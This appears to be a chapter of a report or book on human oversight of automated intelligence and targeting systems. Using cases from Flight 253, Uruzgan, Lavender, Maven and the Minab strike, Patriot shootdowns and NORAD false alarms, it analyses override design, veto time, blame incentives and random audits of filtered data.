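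US agencies had this last problem before the invasion of Iraq. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) issued a notice that one source on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report. A presidential commission found in 2005 that analysts had still relied on the report in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate. Secretary of State Colin Powell then used it in his speech to the United Nations in February 2003.

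Engineers who do not know whether two estimates share errors can use covariance intersection, a method Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997. If two position estimates each have a variance of 100 square metres, standard fusion treats them as independent and gives a combined variance of 50, while covariance intersection gives 100. This avoids false confidence but loses the benefit of a second source that really is independent, so it is a poor substitute for knowing where the estimates came from.

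### Flight 253

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to detonate a bomb in his underwear on Northwest Airlines flight 253 from Amsterdam to Detroit. The bomb caught fire without exploding properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

Five weeks earlier, Abdulmutallab's father had told US embassy officials in Nigeria that he feared his son had come under the influence of extremists in Yemen. The embassy reported this, and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) added Abdulmutallab to its database of known or suspected terrorists, which held about 550,000 names. Most people in that database could still fly to the United States. Adding someone to the lists used to stop or search passengers required more specific evidence, and staff judged that the father's warning did not meet that standard.

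Other US agencies had intelligence that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning an attack, including fragments about a man who turned out to be Abdulmutallab. A White House review in January 2010 concluded that analysts at the NCTC and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had access to this information but did not connect it. The State Department had also misspelled his name in a search and at first believed he had no US visa. The Senate Intelligence Committee listed 14 failures in its own 2010 review. For example, CIA staff had searched for his name too narrowly, and a misconfigured computer kept some FBI analysts from seeing relevant reports.

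This is the fourth row of the table. Staff compared the father's warning with the threshold before anyone had combined it with the other reports, so each piece of evidence seemed weaker than all of it would have together. Officials later relaxed the standard so that one credible tip could be enough to put someone on a watchlist. That makes another such miss less likely, but more people could be listed because of a single mistaken or malicious informant. Alternatively, a record just below the threshold could trigger a search for related reports. This would take more of the analysts' time, but nobody would face extra screening unless the search found something.

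The investigators who conducted the reviews already knew the bomber's name, so they could pick out the few relevant reports. Analysts in December 2009 had to find those reports among many others about threats that came to nothing.

### The Uruzgan strike

Two months later, in Uruzgan province in Afghanistan, people lost important information after someone had recognised it. On 21 February 2010, US helicopters fired on three vehicles and killed as many as 23 civilians. A Predator drone had been following the convoy for more than three hours. Its crew, at an Air Force base in Nevada, watched the video and talked by radio to the special forces in Afghanistan. Video analysts in Florida watched the same video and typed what they saw into a chat window.

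The analysts reported seeing children. The crew doubted this, and later messages described "adolescents" instead. The ground commander, who depended on what the crew told him, came to believe that the vehicles carried only men of fighting age. Each time someone passed on the observation, it lost some detail and uncertainty, and the commander could not go back to the original.

Military officials who spoke to *The New York Times* in 2011 blamed information overload. The crew had been following the drone's video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the official investigation, placed more emphasis on the crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting. The transcript shows the crew looking for evidence of weapons and discounting evidence of children. Fewer feeds would help if overload was the main cause. If the crew had already made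 up their minds, letting the commander read the video analysts' messages himself would help more, although it would give him another feed to follow. Both explanations could be true, because people who cannot attend to everything may keep the reports that fit what they already believe.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military uses a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets. In a 2023 interview, Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said its targeting unit had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, up from about 50 a year.

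A second system, Lavender, concerns people. Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war. They said staff often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. They also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 10 per cent were errors.

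If both figures held for the whole list, 3,700 people on it would have been wrongly marked as militants, and checking all 37,000 would have taken one person 206 hours, or about five weeks of work. A precision of 90 per cent would be excellent at the centre but, as with Patriot's shots, is far less reassuring when the next step could be a bomb, often on the person's home.

Some reported errors were failures to identify which records belonged to the same person. One officer said that a militant might give his phone to a son or an older brother, and the army would then bomb that person at home with his family. A brief check that the person carrying the phone was male would not catch this mistake.

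The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. The military said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

Both sides describe fusion, since cross-referencing sources involves deciding which records concern the same person and what they suggest about him. They disagree about whether the analysts really carried out an independent examination. If the officers are right, the practice would fall far short of the control that Amoroso and colleagues want over decision-support systems. Outsiders have not been able to settle this because they would need records of what each analyst opened, for how long, and how often they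 rejected a target.

### Maven in the Iran war

The US military's Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, played a large part in choosing targets during the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). It can also rank targets and propose which unit should attack them and with what weapons. After a strike it can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

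Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that commanders had previously consulted "eight or nine systems", and that Maven put everything in one. This saves a lot of time. But an officer who sees two systems disagree has a reason to investigate, and a combined display may hide that disagreement unless its designers chose to show it.

The White House stated in April that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, and that all were legitimate military targets. News organisations documented the destruction of civilian buildings. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day with the help of Anthropic's Claude model. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the region as head of Central Command (CENTCOM), said that AI tools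 let his staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, summarising Bloomberg's coverage, reports that Pentagon officials insist that human commanders decide on every strike and that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself.

The volume of strikes does not by itself prove that people failed to review the targets. The 13,000 strikes come to about 342 a day, and nine analysts working eight-hour shifts could give each target 12 minutes. Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day at that rate would take 25 analysts, which is still few for such a large organisation, although finding out whether a building has changed its use may take much longer than 12 minutes. The military had also known about many of the fixed targets for years before the war.

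There is also little public evidence that Maven makes strikes safer for civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed Maven's early use in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after the US introduced AI to its targeting there. The increase may have had other causes, such as a change in the number or type of strikes, but Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced the harm.

### The school in Minab

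On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that 157 people were killed, including 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026).

The building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guards base. Between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off, the watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened and a sports field was painted on the asphalt, according to the law and policy site Just Security. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. But the DIA's data still listed the building as part of the base, and CENTCOM used that outdated data to create the strike coordinates, according to sources briefed on the preliminary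 findings and quoted in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

At least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report retold by The Decoder, but in a digital intelligence tool not linked to the official target database. The note never reached the commanders. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out deficiencies in 2020.

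Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the building "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target", and asked what procedures analysts had for reporting their doubts. Repeated approval can create the same false confidence as a copied tip. If each reviewer relied on the previous entry instead of checking a recent image, five approvals would add no more evidence than one, but the entry would seem better supported. The Pentagon has not published what each review involved.

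A second warning apparently did reach the people preparing targets. Three sources said that the target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Linking the databases would have helped with the analyst's note, but not with alerts that officials saw and chose to ignore.

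There were other chances to catch the error. Vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, is optional under US doctrine, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested it. The military had also cut the staff who specialise in preventing civilian harm. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Representative Jason Crow (2026), cites reports that CENTCOM's team had shrunk from more than ten people to one.

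AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. If so, the missiles hit where the military aimed them, and the mistake was in the information about what was there. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected its report.

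### Whether AI played a part

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who told him in March that the error came from the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. The base would have been a "deliberate target", chosen long in advance, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, because an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school. Officials also told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

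Bloomberg later reported a larger role for Maven. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the internal review said Maven took the outdated label from military records and recommended the site as a target for the first day. They also said some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, which would be a case of automation bias. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, which Bloomberg had not disputed.

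These accounts agree that the false label came from records that people maintained. They do not establish whether anyone would have checked the site more carefully if Maven had not recommended it. Answering that would require knowing whether the school was already on the strike list before Maven ranked it, and whether any reviewer opened a recent image. Even if Maven contributed, the organisation that kept the old label and bypassed the alerts would bear much of the responsibility. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups the strike with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 and one on misidentified people in 2021.

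The official findings were still unpublished in late October 2026, although investigators had submitted them to CENTCOM in April. A US official told CNN that the delay was due to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. The official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections.

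CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World reports that Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the official database. That restriction is sensible if it stops the software from overwriting accurate records with wrong guesses, but it means an old label remains until a person acts on the flag.

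### Records that let a person question the picture

A reviewer can question a fused picture only if the system has kept the steps that produced it. For each entry, the centre would need to store:

- a code for the original source, which stays the same however many agencies pass the report on;
- the date when someone last observed the person or place, separately from the date when someone last approved the entry;
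- the records that the software merged, with the match score and the next most likely match;
- any objection, attached to the person or place it concerns and not just to the tool in which an analyst wrote it;
- a list of everything that later used the report, so that a withdrawal reaches all of it;
- what each reviewer opened before approving the entry.

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general format for such histories. It links each piece of data to the activity that produced it and the person or software responsible.

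No reviewer has time to read the full history of every alert, so the screen should show a summary that she can expand to see the rest. Keller's summary could be "two reports, one source, last observed 11 days ago, no objections". Based on press accounts, the summary for the building in Minab would have been something like "imagery seven years old, one unresolved objection from 2019".

Intelligence agencies have good reasons to hide their sources, even from each other. Giving each informant a code would show when two reports came from the same person without naming him, although someone with enough linked reports might guess who he was. To reduce that risk, the software could compare the codes and show the reviewer only the number of separate sources.

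Better records would not have stopped officials from bypassing the alerts about Minab. The system should therefore restrict what people can do when evidence is old. Once the last observation is older than a set limit, the entry could revert to "unverified", and nobody could add it to a target list without recording a new observation or signing for an exception. Staff under pressure might still renew the date without looking, so the system should accept a renewal only with the new image or report attached. An inspector could then check whether the image shows a playground.

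## Override: how a person stops or reverses the machine

A reviewer who finds that an entry is out of date still needs a way to stop the system from acting on it. An override is any act by which a person stops, reverses or reopens a machine's action or sorting decision. There are at least five ways to override a machine, and a system that allows one may not allow the others. Rules often treat them as a single power.

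### Five kinds of override

In the Patriot air-defence system's semi-automatic mode, an operator can stop an engagement by withholding consent. In automatic mode, the operator can veto an engagement before the system fires. Slides from a course on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) call these arrangements management by consent and management by exception. An operator can also abort a missile in flight, according to Hawley's diagram of Patriot's decision cycle.

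Finally, a crew can change the system's mode, which affects every later engagement. Patriot units did this during the 1991 Gulf War, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. At first, computers directed the firing, and stray signals from radar aircraft, jamming pods and airport radars produced false targets. The units later switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire.

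The fifth kind of override is reopening an item that a filter has discarded. The others begin with something on a screen, but here the person must first suspect that the item exists. The organisation must also have stored the item and provided a tool for finding it.

At the invented centre, the reviewer of the three fertiliser messages could have found the letting agent's message if the centre had kept discarded mail for 30 days and let her search it by the suspect's name. That store would hold about 30 million items, nearly all of them about people of no interest to the centre, so it would be sensible to allow searches only for people named in an open alert and to record each search. If reviewers forwarded 60 alerts a day and spent five minutes searching before forwarding each one, the extra work would take a modest 300 of their 4,800 minutes. They would open 25 fewer alerts a day and so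 miss a genuine one about once every three days.

Most override rules don't provide for reopening what the machine has filtered out. The EU's AI Act, the EDPS checklist and the requirement that Amoroso and colleagues propose for decision-support systems cover only what the machine has shown someone.

### What a working override needs

An override works only if a person notices that something is wrong, understands it well enough to choose, has the time and authority to act, and has a control that does what they expect. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish describe six similar dimensions of control that a NATO team developed: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. Each is a matter of degree. Boardman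 and McNeish write that people without enough time, understanding or influence have only "an illusion of human control".

One person may meet some of the conditions while a colleague meets the rest. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American jets in 2024, the carrier strike group's first sign of trouble came from its lawyer, who noticed friendly markings on a track that the Navy had identified as an enemy missile. The officer supervising the battle could have ordered a ceasefire but was slow to do so. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to stop. The ship had also targeted a third jet but never fired on it.

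A live override is not always possible. Boardman and McNeish mention jammed communications, threats that arrive too fast, and more systems than the available people can supervise. People then have to rely on limits they set beforehand, including conditions that make the system abort.

### A 60-second veto

Suppose the centre lets the filter send its highest-scoring alerts straight to the police unless a reviewer vetoes them within 60 seconds. Each alert contains three messages of 40 words, and the reviewer is busy with another file when one appears. Her minute might go like this:

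| Step | Seconds needed | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert and turn to it | 10 | 50 |
| Read 120 words at 240 words a minute | 30 | 20 |
| Check a second source, such as a business register | 40 | −20 |
| Press the veto button and confirm | 5 | −25 |

She needs 85 seconds, so the police receive the alert 25 seconds before she can stop it. If she skips the second source, she finishes with 15 seconds to spare, but she can catch only errors visible in the messages.

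A window of exactly 85 seconds would not be enough either, because some cases take longer. If her times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, she needs 118 seconds (85 + 1.645 × 20) to finish 95 per cent of the time. If two alerts arrive together and she spends 45 seconds on one without checking a second source, she has 15 seconds left for the other, half of what she needs to read it.

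The centre's alerts can usually wait, so it could avoid the problem by adding a "hold" button that stops the clock. The reviewer would need perhaps 20 seconds to notice an alert, glance at it and press the button, and could then take the usual 12 minutes. An air-defence crew cannot delay its decision in this way. The MIT slides give a flight time of three to four minutes for the Iraqi Al-Samoud missile. An 85-second check would take up between a third and a half of that, and the crew also needs time for the radar to detect the missile and for the interceptor to reach it.

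### The F/A-18 over Karbala

On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying an F/A-18 over Iraq on his way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Patriot batteries near Karbala were defending American ground troops. Eleven days earlier, a Patriot had shot down the British Tornado. Afterwards, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, this was apparently meant to give them a "second look" before the system fired again.

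The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre then mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Reports from two batteries may have seemed to confirm each other, but if the same interference affected both radars, the second report added no independent evidence.

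The battalion's tactical director, who supervised the batteries, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare to fire, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Two interceptors launched. A Patriot interceptor of this type turns on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker had no missile to detect, but White's jet was nearby. White's father said in interviews cited in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* that White saw the launches and tried to escape, but the interceptors destroyed his plane in less than ten seconds.

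The effect of the order depended on a setting that the order did not mention:

| Patriot's mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

In automatic mode, Patriot fired when a track was labelled as a threat and a launcher was ready. Keeping the launchers on standby therefore let the crew withhold consent, although the designers had presumably meant standby for something else. Once the software had labelled the false track a missile, readying a launcher was the only step left before firing. The order to ready one was then in effect an order to fire, though its wording had not changed. In semi-automatic mode the same order would have done no harm, because someone would still have had to authorise the shot.

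US Central Command wrote in its published summary of the investigation that the command centre violated the procedures for obtaining "launch status", but did not explain how. This is compatible with Hawley's account. Following the procedures might have saved White, but so might a separate control for the second look, or an on-screen warning that the launcher would fire as soon as it was ready.

An Army board found that the tactical director had enough evidence at the time to abort the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand for not doing so. Hawley calls that finding hindsight bias and thinks the crew never knew for certain that they had engaged a jet. If White's father was right, the officer had ten seconds to abort, about as long as the centre's reviewer needs just to notice an alert.

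The centre could easily make a similar mistake. Suppose it stopped automatic alerts by disconnecting its link to the police. If a technician later reconnected the link to send a routine report, all the queued alerts would go out too.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

Nuclear early warning gives people more chances to stop a mistake, because it divides the response into stages. In 1980, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) analysed data from satellites and radars and passed the results to other command posts. These included the Pentagon's and that of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators, describe three levels of conference between the posts:

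- In a missile display conference, duty officers evaluate the data.
- A threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts preliminary steps to protect forces.
- A missile attack conference brings in the President.

Between January 1979 and June 1980, the posts held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America, or roughly two a week. They held only four threat assessment conferences, and they had never held a missile attack conference. (Congress's auditors count a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980, in GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). But according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from that day, staff contained the alarm below this level.)

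The most convincing false alarm came on 9 November 1979, when data simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning system. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) stresses that the displays showed what operators would expect to see in an all-out attack. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) recounts that ten fighters and the President's airborne command post took off, though the President was not aboard.

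Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, later described a call at three in the morning to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the President's national security adviser. Brzezinski heard that 2,200 missiles were on their way and was a minute from calling the President when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive places this call in the November alarm, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates blames exercise tapes, which fits November, but the time of the call fits the June alarm, which began at 2.26 a.m. in Washington.

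In the June alarm, SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. SAC staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still sent bomber crews to start their engines. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's post received a different warning. A faulty chip was replacing some of the zeros with 2s in a routine message that gave the number of missiles launched.

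Within minutes, staff at all the posts had concluded that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the supposed launches followed no sensible pattern, and the posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered protective measures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening. As with the F/A-18, an act meant to control the system set off another action, but this time people could call the aircraft back.

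Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly and many steps remained before any attack. In 1985 GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom the National Security Archive cites, argued that the result might have been worse if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The staged procedure worked, but only in peacetime and with sensors that showed nothing unusual.

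### Stanislav Petrov

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was valid. He correctly judged it a malfunction. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) attributes his judgment to his understanding of the limits of machine analysis.

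Petrov did not endorse the warning, but he also did not control any missiles. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, so the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war is unproven. Much of the story also depends on his own later recollections.

In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov judged a Soviet missile warning to be false, partly because he expected a real American attack to involve many more missiles than the five on his screen. That was sensible, but the same reasoning would have made the November 1979 alarm seem real, when NORAD's false data showed a massive attack. Checking whether other sensors agree is safer than asking whether an attack looks plausible, because false data can show a plausible attack.

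The Carnegie Council paper questions whether someone supervising a modern system could do what Petrov did. It argues that he had 30 minutes, whereas automated systems now act in milliseconds, and that supervisors get bored, lose their skills and cannot understand every part of a complex system. The time comparison is loose, since 30 minutes is roughly the whole flight of a long-range missile and Petrov's superiors would have needed most of it. But Petrov's judgement mattered because the Soviet procedure waited for it, so the paper's argument is strong for systems that act without waiting.

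### Whether AI buys time to decide

Whether AI would give leaders more time in a nuclear alarm, or whether checking its output would use up the gain, comes down to one sum:

net gain = time saved by faster detection − extra time spent checking

If AI recognised a launch 60 seconds sooner than older systems, but staff took 90 seconds longer to work out why it had raised the alarm than they took to check the older systems' warnings, leaders would lose 30 seconds. Amoroso and colleagues expect AI warnings to need extra checking but do not measure how much, so they show only that the gain could disappear.

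Faster detection may also not help leaders confirm an attack any sooner. In the 1980 system, satellites detected missiles shortly after launch, but the radars that could confirm an attack by land-based missiles picked them up several minutes later. Software can't bring a missile into a radar's view sooner. If leaders wait for the radar, a minute saved on satellite data gives them an extra minute that they could use to gather advisers or protect forces while they wait.

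AI is more likely to save time on work that people can check quickly. In June 1980, software that compared the command posts' screens could have immediately flagged that their numbers disagreed, and an officer could have confirmed this by telephone. A warning of an attack without supporting detail takes much longer to check. Skipping the check would be dangerous, both practically and legally. Amoroso and colleagues note that lawyers have barely explored the legal consequences when a state uses force in good faith because an AI system wrongly reported a nuclear attack.

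### Blame for overriding, and for not overriding

Even a person with enough time may hesitate to override a machine. Amoroso and colleagues describe the uneven blame that operators expect. Suppose an operator expects nine units of blame for overriding a machine that was right, and one unit for following a machine that was wrong. If p is the probability that the machine is wrong, the expected blame is 9 × (1 − p) for overriding and p for following, so overriding is safer for the operator only when p is above 0.9. If the two errors do equal harm, people should override whenever p is above 0.5, but an operator who wants to avoid blame will still follow the machine when p is between 0.5 and 0.9.

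Superiors can strengthen this incentive by what they reward. An Israeli intelligence source quoted by Amoroso and colleagues said that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". In such a unit, a reviewer who rejects a target lowers the count by which the team is judged.

After an accident, people can be blamed for not overriding the machine. Hawley found that Patriot's culture before the 2003 war emphasised "trusting the system without question", yet the Army's board later wanted to reprimand an officer for failing to stop it. The Navy removed the Gettysburg's captain from command about a month after the shootdown. Fear of such blame could make people stop the machine too often, but it has little influence on a crew that has never seen the machine fail.

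People can also override a machine that is right. About eight of the 11 alerts that the centre might send automatically each day are genuine. Suppose the reviewer vetoes 80 per cent of the three false alerts and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the genuine ones. She then stops 2.4 false alerts and 0.8 genuine ones a day. If a veto deletes the alert, the centre loses a genuine case on most days, but if a veto sends the alert for an ordinary 12-minute review, her mistake only delays the case.

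Senators Hart and Goldwater praised how early-warning controllers had recognised false data in June 1980, but asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack that came just after it. People who have correctly dismissed several warnings may dismiss the next one too quickly. The senators also doubted that checklists could cover every such case, though they thought them essential under the pressure of a real attack.

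### A model procedure

The centre could base its procedure on the hold button. Any reviewer could use it to hold any outgoing alert without stopping the rest of the system. A hold would send the alert for full review and never delete it.

If nobody answers an alert, the default in the centre's authority table should apply, so the system holds the alert unless lives may be at risk. The right default depends on which error people can undo. The Soviet Union chose a dangerous default for Perimeter, a system it developed in the 1980s in case an attack killed its leaders. If contact with them was lost and other conditions were met, a few officers in a bunker could launch a nuclear strike. This made it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but made a communications failure more dangerous.

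Whoever places a hold should tell a second analyst immediately, and the system should notify everyone who has already received the alert. The reviewer should be able to see exactly what the police see. Until June 1980, NORAD staff could not see what their computers were sending to the other command posts, and NORAD added a display of this output only after the false alarms. The rule-setter should hear about each hold the same day and tell the reviewer what came of it. After the Gettysburg incident, Navy investigators found that aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat, and cited this as a reason the aircrew's accounts had leaked.

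The system should automatically log the time, the mode, what the screen showed and which controls people used. Reviewers should give their reasons afterwards, because typing would use up the veto window. Petrov later said his superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his log during the alarm. The log should also include alerts that went out because nobody acted, so that the centre does not mistake an absent reviewer for one who agreed. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages that its own equipment produced, and its spokesmen could only estimate that there were two or three a year.

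Drills should test every control in every mode, since the order that killed White would have been harmless in another mode. They should include genuine alerts as well as false ones, or staff will learn that the right answer is always to stop. Drills can also cause accidents. During a 1992 exercise, a US Navy officer gave a firing order that he meant as practice, and the crew launched two real missiles, which hit a Turkish destroyer and killed five of its crew. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* quotes him protesting that he "never said that this was real world". NORAD caused its false alarm of 6 June 1980 by trying to reproduce the earlier fault on its operational system, and bomber crews started their engines again. The centre should therefore run most drills on a separate copy of its software, as NORAD later arranged to do. When it has to test the real link to the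 police, it should warn them first and use test messages that nobody could mistake for alerts.

Staff who stop the system in good faith need protection even when they are wrong. Anyone who later assesses a hold should judge it by what was on the screen at the time, and should judge decisions to let an alert through the same way. If the operator in the earlier calculation then expected equal blame for either error, she would override at 50 per cent instead of 90. The protection should not cover malice or a refusal to read the alerts, and a reviewer who holds nearly everything may need more training. The centre should put these terms in writing beforehand, because a reviewer with 20 seconds left has no time to ask whether she will be blamed.

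## Checking what the filter discarded

A hold button works only on alerts. To correct a miss, someone at the centre has to discover it first. In their daily work, the analysts open 400 alerts and learn which ones are false, but they learn nothing about the 20 or so genuine items among the 999,600 that the filter did not flag.

An organisation that judges its filter by the alerts may therefore welcome a change that makes the filter worse. If the rule-setter raised the threshold from 3.37 to 4, the centre would get about 49 alerts a day, 17 of them genuine. Precision would rise from 7.5 to 35 per cent and the analysts would have far fewer false alarms to read, but misses would rise from 20 to 33 a day.

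Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that reviewed alerts alone can never put a useful limit on the number of misses. Their proof compares two situations with identical alerts and identical reviewer judgements, where the only difference is whether none or all of the unflagged items are genuine. A method that uses only the reviewed alerts must give the same answer in both, so a method that is valid when all of them are genuine can never rule out that possibility. Nobody at the centre would believe that every unflagged item is genuine, but the centre's estimate of 20 misses assumes that scores follow bell curves, and reading more alerts cannot confirm that assumption below the threshold.

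### Random sampling

The most direct check is to read a random sample of the unflagged items. If 20 of the 999,600 are genuine, that is one in 49,980. The chance that n randomly chosen items include no genuine one is (1 − 20/999,600)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, this has to equal 0.05, so:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 20/999,600) ≈ 150,000

Under the "rule of three", a statistical shortcut, a reviewer needs to look at about 3k items to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing something that occurs once in k items.

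The formula allows auditors to draw the same item twice. If they never do, they need to read slightly fewer items. When they read a fraction f of the items, they miss each genuine item with probability 1 − f, and they miss all 20 with probability of about (1 − f)²⁰. Setting this second probability to 0.05 gives f = 0.139, or about 139,000 items.

At 12 minutes each, reviewing 150,000 items would take the whole team 375 days. If the centre instead set aside 40 of its 400 daily reviews for the audit, it would find a missed item about once every three and a half years. Combining several days' items does not help, because the ordinary items increase as fast as the genuine ones.

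A smaller sample is easy to misread. If auditors read 3,000 unflagged items and find no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the rule of three, which would mean about 1,000 misses a day.

A cleverer procedure can't avoid most of the work either, unless it assumes something about where the misses are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit on the number of items auditors must read, which applies even when they choose each item based on what they have already found. To wrongly rule out 20 misses at most 5 per cent of the time, and to give the all-clear at least 95 per cent of the time when there are no misses, the centre's auditors would have to read at least 45,000 items on average.

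All these figures assume that auditors recognise every genuine item they read. If they recognised 70 per cent, the sample of 150,000 would have to grow to about 214,000. They might well recognise fewer, since people miss more targets when targets are rare, and targets in most experiments are far more common than one in 50,000.

### Elusion tests in legal review

Lawyers have used this kind of sampling for years. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software often decides which documents a lawyer reads. An elusion test estimates the share of relevant documents among those that nobody reviewed.

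In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*, the United States District Court, N.D. Illinois (2018), ordered any party that used software to filter documents to check the results once it thought its review was complete. The party had to draw three random samples: 500 documents that the review had identified as relevant, 500 that a human reviewer had rejected, and 2,000 that the software had excluded from human review. An expert would then judge all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from.

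Suppose the review identified 100,000 documents as relevant, people rejected 200,000 and the software excluded a million. If the expert finds 450, 10 and 40 relevant documents in the three samples, the estimates are:

- found: 100,000 × 450/500 = 90,000;
- wrongly rejected by people: 200,000 × 10/500 = 4,000;
- missed by the software: 1,000,000 × 40/2,000 = 20,000.

The detection rate, which lawyers call recall, is 90,000 ÷ 114,000, or 79 per cent. Under the order, a rate of 70 to 80 per cent is consistent with an adequate review, but the figure is not decisive. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are new and important or merely repeat what the review found. If a substantial number of them matter, the review continues and the parties repeat the test as needed. A special master, a court-appointed expert, settles disagreements.

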